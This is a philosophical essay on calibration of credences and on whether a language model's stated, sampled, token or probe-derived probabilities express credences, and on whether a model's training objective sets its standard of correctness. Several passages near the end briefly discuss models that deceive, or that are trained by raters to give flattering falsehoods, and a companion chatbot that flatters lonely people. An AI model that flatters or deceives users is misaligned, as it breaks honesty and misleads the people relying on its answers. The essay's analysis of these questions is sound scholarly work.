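Dawid's main result, from 1982, is about a forecaster who believes the numbers he announces, which the random forecaster needn't do. If the believing forecaster's credences obey the rules of probability and he learns each outcome before making the next forecast, he must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run.

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 70% considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, whatever has happened so far. If he bought such tickets forever, he would expect his average profit to approach zero, which requires 70% of them to pay. The same reasoning applies to any selection of days, such as Tuesdays or days after a storm, as long as we decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather.

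Someone can be certain that his credences are calibrated and still be wrong. In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These credences obey the rules of probability, and the person expects all his forecasts to be correct, but one would probably fail within days.

Dawid found the result troubling for a different reason. Suppose that each day a forecaster chooses a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and over many days 80% of the maximums are above it. It seems sensible for him to start choosing higher temperatures. But his original credences already specified how he would respond to each day's weather, and they gave a 50% chance every day regardless of his record, so he departs from them if he corrects himself because of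 that record. Dawid concludes that it can't always be rational to stick to one's original probabilities, because the forecaster gives miscalibration a probability of zero although he can't sensibly regard it as impossible. He recommends treating one's credences like a statistical program, which we use until it stops working and then change.

Kadane doesn't think the forecaster's confidence is unreasonable. He replies that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, and that nobody could list in advance how they would respond to every future discovery. This second point seems to help Dawid too, since a forecaster who hasn't anticipated everything has more reason to revise credences that are doing badly. Dawid had left open whether some coherent credences could depend on their own record in a way that removed any risk of miscalibration, but Oakes (1985) proved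 that none can.

Without feedback, a rational person may not expect to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, for events whose order makes no difference to her, she expects to be calibrated only if she considers them independent. Suppose a student has learned the answers to twenty questions from one textbook. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the book is reliable and all twenty answers are right, and a 10% chance that they are all wrong. Her credence in each answer should be 0.9, so she is certain to be miscalibrated on these questions even though she has made no mistake.

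### Calibration as a test of scores

Ramsey's remark can also be used without assuming that calibration is an aim. Robert Williams and Pettigrew interpret it as a condition, the Calibration Test, on measures of inaccuracy. Suppose someone has the same credence in three propositions, and two of them are true. The test requires that, on any acceptable measure, 2/3 is the most accurate single credence she could give all three.

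Squared error passes, because her total error is 0.67 with credences of 2/3 and rises to 1 if she becomes certain of all three. The absolute-value score fails, because her total error falls from 1.33 to 1 when she makes the same change. Williams and Pettigrew prove that, among measures that also change smoothly and add up the errors on separate propositions, exactly the strictly proper ones pass.

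This is a better reason for strict propriety than a preference for one kind of distance over another. Someone who likes the absolute-value score could still insist that certainty is best here, since it makes two of the three credences perfect, but many people will find Ramsey's judgement about the toadstools more convincing. However, the test gives calibration only a limited role, because it is no objection to someone who can tell the propositions apart and has credences of 1, 1 and 0, which are better than a credence of 2/3 in each.

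### Calibration to known chances

Some philosophers call a credence "calibrated" when it matches a chance the person has evidence about. In *Calibration for epistemic causality*, the philosopher of science Jon Williamson (2019) argues that a norm requiring this match is the most fundamental rule for responding to evidence with degrees of belief. A single credence can be calibrated in this sense. For example, Nora's credence of 0.7 in drawing a red ball matches the chance given by the label she trusts, whatever she draws and whatever her other credences are.

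But calibration in this sense is a way of respecting evidence, and a record of forecasts and outcomes can't measure whether a credence does that. Nora satisfies the norm even though the label is wrong. The reference class problem can also return, since a forager who knows the frequencies for small toadstools and for toadstools under birches still has to work out the chance for a small toadstool under a birch.

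### Reliable ways of forming credences

Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine out of ten days like today are followed by sun, while Halim just likes the sun. Pettigrew uses this case to introduce reliabilism, according to which Aafira's credence is justified and Halim's isn't because of how each was formed. A process for forming full beliefs is reliable if most of those beliefs are true. Jeff Dunn proposes that a process for forming credences is reliable if it is calibrated, or nearly so. For example, about 90% of the propositions to which it gives 0.9 should be true, counting the credences it produces in both the actual world and similar possible situations. Dunn suggests that justification may also require other virtues.

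This account handles the case of the student with the textbook better than testing her twenty answers does. If 90% of the textbooks she might have used are reliable, her way of forming credences is calibrated across those possible textbooks, even though her actual answers are either all right or all wrong.

However, we can describe the process behind a credence in many ways. Pettigrew imagines seeing a red cloth on his desk and becoming confident that it is there. His credence could have come from a process that gives a high credence in any light, which may be poorly calibrated, or from one that gives a high credence only in good light, which may be well calibrated. This is the generality problem, which resembles the reference class problem. Pettigrew adopts Juan Comesaña's solution, which identifies the process by what the person actually based the credence on, so the relevant group doesn't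 depend on how someone else classifies the credence.

Pettigrew argues that, with that solution, Dunn's view agrees with one that Weng Hong Tang developed separately. On Tang's view, a justified credence matches the objective probability of the proposition, given that the person has the grounds on which the credence is based. Tang adds a condition about further evidence. Suppose you see a white ball numbered 73, drawn from an urn in which half the balls are white. If you consider only the number, a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white matches the probability given that ground, but you have ignored the ball's colour. Pettigrew prefers to say that your credence fits the ground you used but not your total evidence, and that these are two kinds of justification.

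Halim's case may still be a problem for reliabilists. If he lives somewhere that is sunny on 90% of days, and his wish for sun is independent of the weather, the probability of sun given his wish is also 0.9. His credence then fits the ground he used, so it has the first kind of justification, even though he is only wishing. Reliabilists could reply that wishful thinking in general is unreliable, but Comesaña's solution doesn't let them describe his reasoning that broadly.

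Pettigrew's own objection, which he calls the Connection Problem, is that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why justified credences are worth having. Calibration can't explain why they are worth having, since it is so easy to achieve with credences of 0.5. A credence could also match many other quantities, such as the share of people with the same grounds who hold an opinion on the subject, and nobody thinks that would make it better. Pettigrew once held that the aim of a credence is to match objective probability, but he now rejects that too.

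Pettigrew's solution is that a credence is justified if it has the highest expected accuracy given the person's grounds. If the objective probability of sun is 0.9, a credence of 0.9 has the highest expected accuracy on any strictly proper score, so Pettigrew agrees with Dunn and Tang about which credences are justified. But he thinks they are justified by their expected accuracy, and calibration follows from that. This connects justification to something valuable, although someone could still ask why expected accuracy should matter when we calculate it from probabilities the person may not know.

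### What calibration can be good for

Calibration does not seem to be a standard of correctness for a single credence. The two foragers have the same credence about the same toadstool, and one is calibrated and the other is not only because their other opinions differ. Known chances do provide a standard for single credences, but it is a standard of evidence, and credences can be calibrated without meeting it.

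Calibration is more plausible as a virtue of a whole body of credences. If the forager has a credence of 0.9 about each of his ten toadstools, he could reduce his total error by lowering every credence to 0.7, without learning more about any particular toadstool. His miscalibration is therefore a fault, but it is a fault because it makes him less accurate. The student's case shows that this kind of fault needn't be irrational. Calibration is a better standard for her way of forming credences, which can be reliable even when a particular set of answers isn't calibrated. But Halim shows that a calibrated process may not be enough for justification.

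Calibration can also be evidence of knowledge, especially when someone gives different probabilities to different claims without learning the outcomes while forecasting. It is much weaker evidence if the person used those outcomes to adjust the probabilities.

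## Do a language model's probabilities express credences?

The forager has a credence about each toadstool whether or not anyone asks him. A language model produces many numbers between 0 and 1, but it isn't obvious that any of them is its credence in anything. If models have no credences, we can still compare their numbers with outcomes, but we can't criticise a model for being more confident than its evidence supports.

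### Four readings of one proposition

Researchers have four main ways to look for a model's credence in a proposition such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which is true.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The probability the model states, either as a number or in words, is called its verbalised confidence. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

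Researchers can also ask the model 100 times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher. Or they can ask it whether the statement is true or false and read the probability it gives the token "True". They can also train a probe, a small separate program that predicts whether a sentence is true from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output).

Suppose a model states 95% confidence, names Fincher in 80 of 100 trials and gives "True" a probability of 0.7, while a probe gives 0.9. If the model has a single credence in the proposition, at most one of these numbers equals it. Real models also produce gaps this large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token-probability confidence on the same questions.

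We could find out a person's credences by paying her according to the Brier score, a method Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Because the score is strictly proper, she can expect to earn the most by stating her real credence. But a model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

### Literal confidence

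Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 80% confident, they generally mean it literally. If this were shorthand for next-token probabilities, researchers would attribute confidence only about which token comes next, but they also attribute confidence about films and capital cities. Many of these researchers also say that they want models to be honest about their internal states, which makes sense only if models have such states. This counts against reading "80% confident" as shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model. The argument is less convincing when applied to an engineer who just wants to filter out unreliable answers, and Keeling and Street allow for exceptions.

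Their second claim is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. They mean credences of the same kind as ours, which help to cause behaviour, and they assume that a computer could have such states. A model's reports of its own confidence are poor evidence, because it learned to imitate people, who often report how confident they are. A better argument is that credences might explain what models can do. For example, after moving through a simulated environment by text commands, a model can describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might do this using only statistical patterns it learned from language.

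Probes provide some support for the claim that language models have credences. They predict truth better than chance, so the models' activations must contain information about it. Keeling and Street reply that a probe could do this by detecting a model's desires, if those desires happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the activations represent truth in the way beliefs do, they may not represent degrees of confidence.

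Their third claim is that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may not detect them.

### Temperature and sampling

A model draws its answer at random, so it might give 95% the first time we ask about Fincher and 80% the next. Asking many times reveals the whole distribution of answers, but it depends on settings the user chooses.

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

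probability of token k = e^(logit k / T) / Σ e^(logit i / T)

T is the temperature, which the user can set. Suppose the only possible answers to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" are "Yes", with a logit of 2, and "No", with a logit of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The model's parameters are the same in every row. If the model has a credence about Fincher, that credence presumably depends on those parameters and not on a setting that people change to vary the text.

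The sampling method can have an even larger effect. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. At a temperature of 1 and p = 0.7, the probability of "Yes" alone exceeds p, so all 100 answers will be "Yes". With p = 1, about 73 of the 100 answers will be "Yes".

Keeling and Street think this problem has a solution, because some settings aren't arbitrary. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, and sampling with p = 1 draws from the model's full distribution. Together, these settings preserve the probabilities that training produced.

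This leaves open why those probabilities should match a credence. A person with a credence of 0.73 that Fincher directed the film would probably name him all 100 times, since he is her best guess each time. Counting her answers would therefore give the wrong credence, and Keeling and Street say that we lack an account of why the method should work for a model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that answer frequencies often match accuracy in base models, so they contain information about which answers are right, but this doesn't show that they are the model's confidence.

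### From "Yes" to a proposition

The probability of a token also isn't yet a probability of a proposition. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities when we ask whether Fincher directed the film:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure", "Absolutely" and other ways of agreeing | 0.20 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" | 0.02 |

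If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.5. This seems too low, because the model can agree in other ways. Including their probabilities gives 0.7, but some of the remaining probability is on replies that have nothing to do with Fincher. If we count only agreement and disagreement, which have a total probability of 0.9, the credence is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

Keeling and Street reject all three proposals. The last one excludes "triangle" because the word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but it also excludes "Probably", which does. It is hard to see how to include "Probably", because the word already expresses a degree of confidence and the model also assigns it a probability. Words like this may not correspond to a definite number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people disagree about whether "possible" means a chance near zero or near 50%. Models also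 give different probabilities when we reword the question, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and there seems to be no reason to prefer one wording.

Hofweber and colleagues defend something very close to the proposal that gives 0.78. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. Researchers ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for replies that dissent. Then

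credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

In practice, they suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation.

They deliberately leave out hedged replies. "I am quite sure that p" asserts p and also comments on the speaker's confidence. We want to ask whether that comment fits the credence, and we couldn't if the comment had helped to determine the credence. This is a good reason to exclude hedged replies, but the remaining replies may not be representative. Suppose a model replies "Probably" with a probability of 0.89, "Yes" with 0.10 and "No" with 0.01. The formula gives a credence of 0.91, based on replies that make up only 11% of the total probability.

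The formula also uses one fixed wording of the question, with no justification for choosing that wording. The result still depends on temperature, although Hofweber and colleagues could adopt Keeling and Street's solution to that problem.

On this account, a model's credences in p and in not-p needn't add up to 1. If a model had a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film and 0.4 that he didn't, Hofweber and colleagues would see this as a flaw in the model's rationality, not in their definition. That is reasonable, since people can have incoherent credences too. But the model might just tend to answer "Yes" to anything, and then the numbers would reflect that tendency rather than a view about Fincher. The formula can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't detect lying, because it measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. They don't claim that every model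 the formula applies to has beliefs, since they think a model trained only to predict text may have none.

### Measuring and eliciting

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to put a percentage after each answer so that customers know which answers to check. It can train the model until the percentages are calibrated, and they will then serve that purpose whether or not they match anything inside the model. Keeling and Street call this eliciting a probability, as opposed to measuring a credence.

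Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. For example, a model might learn to write the answers and percentages that a particular quiz contestant would give. If 70% of the answers she rates at 70% are right, the same will be true of the model's, but the percentages will express her confidence. The model would need some information about which questions she finds hard, but that isn't the same as the model itself being unsure of the answers.

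Good calibration can't show that a method has found the model's credences, or even help us choose between methods that disagree. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One method assigns 0.8 to every answer. Another assigns 0.9 to 80 of the answers, 72 of which are right, and 0.4 to the other 20, 8 of which are right. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but they disagree about every answer.

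### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein think we should look for beliefs in the activations, since researchers can inspect and change these precisely. Sceptics say that a program for predicting text can't have beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth might be a means of predicting text. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and produced creatures that track the truth in some areas.

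Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows how a probe can go wrong. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that accurately classified statements as true or false, but the statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently detected some feature that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

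They propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what the probe reads be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know about. If the representation comes in degrees, a strictly proper score should measure its accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to test. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, since a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would fit most test sentences as well as one that tracks "this is true".

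Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", it should give about 0.1 to the negation and about 0.9 to "*Fight Club*'s director was Fincher". It should also work on compound sentences, such as one that joins a claim about Fincher to one about Paris.

Uniformity requires one way of decoding the activations to work for films, cities and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that models don't meet this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that activations sometimes represent truth differently in affirmative and negated sentences, even when both are about cities.

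The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. For example, researchers could alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation as a belief.

These conditions answer several of Keeling and Street's objections. Temperature and sampling make no difference for a given sentence, because the probe reads the activations before either has an effect. A representation that changed with the wording would fail the coherence test. The use condition helps to rule out a desire that merely correlates with truth. For example, a model that wanted to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs, but it would behave very differently from an honest one. Herrmann and Levinstein admit, however,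 that nobody understands these models well enough to test for use thoroughly.

The objection about degrees is harder to answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that many probes need labelled examples, which bring in information from outside the model. A reading of 0.9 might then mean only that 90% of the training sentences with similar activations were true. The probe would be calibrated, but the uncertainty could lie in the probe's reading of a model that simply represents the sentence as true.

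### Do the numbers fit together?

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson tested the coherence of 60 small models, which they trained from scratch on texts in an artificial language that could express only the order of 200 objects. The texts for each model came from 15 simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with each other. To find a model's degree of belief that a comes before b, Betz and Richardson deleted the relation from the sentence and recorded the probability that the model gave to the symbol for "before".

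The models' degrees of belief in contradictory sentences added up to 1. This was partly to be expected, because both numbers came from the same gap in the same sentence, and only two symbols could sensibly fill it. The models did worse on other rules. For example, changing the order of two pieces of evidence could change their degree of belief.

Betz and Richardson suggest that training on many authors works like a vote. Suppose three authors put the objects a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that followed the majority on each pair would rank the objects in a cycle, even though every author was consistent.

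Betz and Richardson then trained each model on texts it had written from its own strongest beliefs, which made the models' degrees of belief considerably more coherent. When the models learned something that contradicted their earlier beliefs, they adjusted many of their other beliefs in roughly the right direction. Betz and Richardson call them at most "noisy Bayesian agents". This is good evidence that a text predictor's probabilities can become roughly coherent. But the artificial language had no hedges and hardly any synonyms, so the experiment avoided most of the difficulties about Fincher.

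Work on models trained on ordinary language has been less encouraging. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in probabilities from probes, and treats these probabilities as estimates rather than direct observations of a unique set of credences. It also distinguishes a belief's strength from how easily new information changes it. Hofweber and colleagues expected the two to be related, since they describe a stronger belief as harder to give up.

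Tests comparing methods have also found large differences. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models stated for conditional sentences with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences as text, and found only a weak correlation. This is unsurprising, because a long true sentence can be very unlikely as text.

The probability a model assigns to an answer and the confidence it states can move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined how a follow-up message affected a model's confidence. In 172 of 200 cases in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the answer's tokens rose but the stated confidence did not, and in 51 of these the stated confidence fell. Other models didn't show the same pattern, but their two kinds of confidence also disagreed.

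One explanation is that a model computes how likely its answer is to be right separately from the confidence it will state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found a signal for each in model activations and that they found the two signals to be geometrically unrelated. If so, the model might have a credence that it fails to report, or it might have only the two signals and no credence.

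In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that even one method can give very different numbers. They calculated the probability of answers from five open models on four sets of questions, changing only the text that came before each answer. The average token score for the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the effect on the comparison with stated confidence came from changing the instruction, plausibly because a bare question, like the one about the capital of France, leaves the model free to answer in a full sentence. The change of context also affected which answers scored highest, so rescaling the numbers isn't enough to correct for it.

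This may help explain why studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang could reverse the result in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set by changing the context. When they supplied an answer for the model to rate, its stated confidence depended on how they had written a correct answer, and differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

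### Do models act on what they state?

Yamin and colleagues test something like Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition without looking inside the model. They give a model a description of a patient and ask for the probability of a disease, then give it the same description in a separate conversation and ask it to choose an action. They then check whether someone who held the stated credence could have made those choices, without assuming anything about which outcomes the model prefers.

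If the stated probability is the model's real credence, the model's choice shouldn't give any more information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for a large group of patients but chooses treatment for only some of them, and those patients have the disease more often than the rest. The model's choices must then depend on information that it left out of the 30%. Yamin and colleagues also require that as the stated probability rises, the choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. They need this second test because a program that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass the first.

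In tasks from four medical settings, the models' choices revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. This is the best evidence here that stated probabilities can work like credences, because it connects them with behaviour. The tests don't require the probabilities to be calibrated, since someone can sincerely hold a credence that is much too high.

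A behaviourist thinks that having credences is just making choices that fit them, and so could conclude that the strongest models nearly have credences, at least in these tasks. Keeling and Street take researchers to be making the stronger claim that the model has an internal state that causes the choices. Passing the tests is compatible with that claim but doesn't establish it.

### Calibration without credences

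A language model's probabilities can be calibrated even if the model has no credences, because calibration depends only on how the probabilities compare with outcomes. We can check a weather program's forecasts without deciding whether the program is confident of rain. A language model's probabilities would also be just as useful to customers if they didn't express credences.

However, some criticisms would no longer make sense. A model that stated 95% when its token probability was 0.7 wouldn't be misreporting its confidence, because it would have none. Joyce's argument that credences should obey the rules of probability also wouldn't apply to the model. It would still apply to a customer who read "95%" and adopted that as her own credence, and her credence would be inaccurate if the answer was wrong.

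If a language model has no credences in its answers, "overconfident" describes a set of numbers and not a state of the model. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token score after a bare question was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, which looks like underconfidence. When the prompt asked for a guess and a probability, the average score was above their accuracy in all 20. If the models had credences in their answers, at least one of these results would be misleading about those credences, but both can be true if they only describe different numbers.

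## Does the training objective decide what counts as correct for a model?

Suppose a base model has an internal state that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. The state is false, but it helps the model predict what people write, because many people think Sydney is the capital. If a person believed this, the belief would be incorrect. Hofweber and colleagues argue that there is nothing wrong with the state in a base model, and that it therefore isn't a belief.

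### The argument from optimisation

They grant that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. Their argument has five steps:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective just because it is false.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states is how well they contribute to whatever training optimised the model to do.
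3. Pretraining optimises a model to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
4. So an internal state of a base model is defective if it makes the model's predictions worse, but not just because it is false.
5. So no internal state of a base model is a belief.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which we can call the optimisation premise. It applies even to a model that predicts text by building a detailed picture of the world, which might well be accurate. If a simpler and less accurate picture led to better predictions, the premise implies that it would be the better one for the model to have.

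Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a base model is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs. People ought to be consistent because the world they are trying to represent contains no contradictions, but a base model learns from text that contains many, so it may need contradictory states.

*Truthful AI* (2021) makes a different claim. It predicts that language modelling alone is unlikely to produce truthful systems, because it trains them to imitate what people would write. Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion would hold even if a base model never wrote anything false, because the truth of its output would only be a fortunate by-product.

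The argument also needs a strong interpretation of the truth norm. If "incorrect" is just what we call a false belief, as Papineau thinks, a base model might have states that function exactly as beliefs do but aren't subject to a norm. The model would then be like one of his schmelievers, and it is hard to see what it would lack.

### When truth becomes the standard

Hofweber and colleagues think some other models may have beliefs. People who rate a model's answers can reward truthful ones, so that training selects internal states partly for helping the model answer truthfully. Developers can connect a model to a camera, so that its states respond to its surroundings as our beliefs respond to what we see. Or they can pretrain it on text they chose because it is true. They must choose the text for its truth because whether the model's states are beliefs depends on what those states are supposed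 to do.

This last exception has an odd result if two developers pretrain identical models on the same text, all of it true, but one chose the text because it was true and the other because it was cheap. The models end up with the same parameters, but only the first developer's model is a candidate for having beliefs. Both models minimised the same loss, so the difference must come from the developers' purposes. But if purposes count, truth may already be part of the standard for many ordinary base models, since a developer may pretrain one as the first stage in building an accurate assistant. Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why that purpose doesn't count when the purpose behind choosing the text does.

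### Does the premise hold for brains?

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected brains for reproduction and still produced creatures that track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because their claim is about what makes a state defective. But the comparison with evolution raises a problem for the optimisation premise.

Suppose that early humans who took every rustle in the grass for a snake survived more often than those who waited to check, and that only one rustle in fifty was a snake. Then 49 out of 50 of these beliefs were false. If the only standard for a brain's states were how well they served reproduction, there would be nothing wrong with the false ones. But they were incorrect, so either our ancestors had no beliefs or the optimisation premise doesn't hold for brains.

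One solution is the theory of proper functions, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped to develop. On this theory, the function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait has persisted. Hearts persisted because they pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, even though natural selection kept them only because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies the theory to neurons that detect edges. Selection kept these neurons because their activity corresponded to real edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in some visual illusions. Our ancestors' beliefs about snakes could be incorrect for the same reason, even if the benefit of detecting real snakes outweighed the harm of frequent false alarms.

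The same reasoning might apply to a base model. Pretraining keeps whatever lowers the loss. If an internal state lowers the loss because it matches the world, then matching the world is its function, even though the loss measures only how well the model predicts tokens. Hofweber and colleagues reply to a similar objection that a model's picture of the world is only a means of learning the text. But a heart that doesn't pump is defective, even though a heart is only a means of survival and reproduction.

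It is less clear whether matching the world is what lowers the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of Poland moving its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A base model that also says "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital, but pretraining would not correct it, because the answer matches what people write. The paper contrasts this with a frog that snaps at small black specks. The frog kept this habit because the specks were usually flies, and it gets no food when a speck isn't one. A base model faces no such penalty from the world, because its loss depends only on the text.

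However, a state deeper inside the model might still have the function of matching the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might first retrieve the real capital and then replace it with a plausible mistake. The paper suggests testing for this by altering a model's activations to correspond more closely either to which cities are capitals or to which words tend to occur together. These differ for pairs such as Australia and Sydney, or Nigeria and Lagos. If the change towards the real capitals improved the model's predictions more, the model would probably be relying on facts about capitals and not just on patterns of words.

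Coelho Mollo and Millière think Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in records of Othello games, already provides some evidence of this kind. Its activations represented each square as empty, "mine" or "yours". When researchers switched a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these activations acquired the function of tracking the board. But the moves in a record completely determine the position, so a model can't track one without tracking the other. Text about capitals, however, can be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case, and expect pretraining to produce such functions only in limited domains.

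*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests that a prompt can set a standard of correctness beyond next-token prediction. In one experiment, the prompt contained a few examples that paired colour words with numerical coordinates. The model had to continue the pattern, and success depended on facts about colours. If prompts can set such a standard, the standard for a model's states could change from one conversation to the next without further training.

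The optimisation premise seems too simple, because the parts of a system can have standards of correctness that differ from the goal of the whole. But nobody has shown which states of an ordinary base model have the function of matching the world, and a state with that function might still not be a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether models have mental states.

If proper functions set the standard, normative independence is false, because a state's standard depends on how training produced it. But the objective alone doesn't decide the standard, since two models could minimise the same loss in different ways and end up with states that have different functions. The theory also has a strange consequence for a case Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine, in which an untrained model's random starting parameters happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. The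 two models would give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that there is no objective basis for calling some of the untrained model's answers correct and others incorrect, because it has no history of selection. Yet a user who asked the untrained model for the capital of Australia and was told "Sydney" would still have good reason to object that the answer was wrong.

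### Truth and what raters believe

Suppose most people who rate a model's answers think Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will reward "Sydney", and training will make that answer more likely. Hofweber and colleagues admit that this kind of training may connect a model only to what the raters believe. They point out that a camera likewise connects a model only to how things appear, and that philosophers have long raised the same worry about human perception.

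Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the case for truth with a simplified example of direct preference optimisation, in which judges always choose the response with more truth and less falsehood. They conclude that this selects internal states for tracking the facts. That is plausible when the judges know the facts, because the truth then helps to explain their choices. But judges always choose the answer they believe, and when they are wrong, training rewards the false answer just as strongly. On subjects where the judges share a mistake, the truth doesn't explain their choices at all. A theory of proper functions might therefore make truth the standard on some subjects but not on others.

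The comparison with perception is only partly useful. Someone who mistakes a stick for a snake can look again, but if every rater makes the same mistake about Australia, their ratings won't correct it. Basing rewards on a program's check of the answers avoids this problem for many questions in mathematics, if the answer key is right.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters reward answers that satisfy them more than answers that are true, or even answers they believe. On his account, they prefer confident, polished answers and penalise admissions of uncertainty. If so, the optimisation premise implies that a flattering falsehood can be exactly what a model's states are supposed to produce. His claim that the reward is indifferent to truth is too strong, because raters often reject answers they recognise as false, and developers often ask them to rate honesty. But he is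 right that truth is at most one of several things that raters reward.

Hofweber and colleagues need only the weaker claim that truth becomes part of the standard, but they recognise that a model can then face conflicting requirements. A model pretrained on contradictory text and then fine-tuned for truthfulness might have inconsistent states. These states would fail the truthfulness requirement but might meet the one from pretraining. The optimisation premise implies both standards. It does not determine whether the states are correct overall.

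### Purposes, interpretation and usefulness

A teacher with a faulty answer key might give a pupil a mark for naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the answer would still be wrong, because the test is meant to find out what the pupil knows about geography. Perhaps a model's standards also come from its purpose and not from the details of its reward. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that tools get their functions from two sources. One is what the designer intended. The other is the effect that explains why people keep making them, as cutting explains why people still make knives.

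Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design makes it miss simple tumours. It works as designed, but it is malfunctioning, since such systems continue to exist only because they detect tumours. Simion and Kelp give priority to the function based on past success when it conflicts with the function the system was designed for. Similarly, if people keep using chat assistants because they give true answers, an assistant that often gives false ones is malfunctioning, whatever its training rewarded. Normative independence then holds in that the loss or reward doesn't set the standard, but the standard still depends on what people want from the tool.

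This account doesn't require models to have beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that truth is the standard. If a companion chatbot stays on the market because it flatters lonely people, its function may be to flatter them. Simion and Kelp's standard also requires a system to work reliably enough, so an assistant could be functioning properly even when it gives a wrong answer. Like calibration, this standard is more useful for judging a way of producing answers than a single credence.

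If designers' intentions can set standards, developers could write those standards down. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes explicit norms for how AI systems should weigh evidence, assess sources and handle uncertainty. The proposal builds on Anthropic's practice of training models against written principles, which people can inspect, contest and revise. But a developer who told a model to trust every rumour would be making a mistake about evidence. If people can contest written norms because they are bad for forming beliefs, some standard must exist that the document doesn't create.

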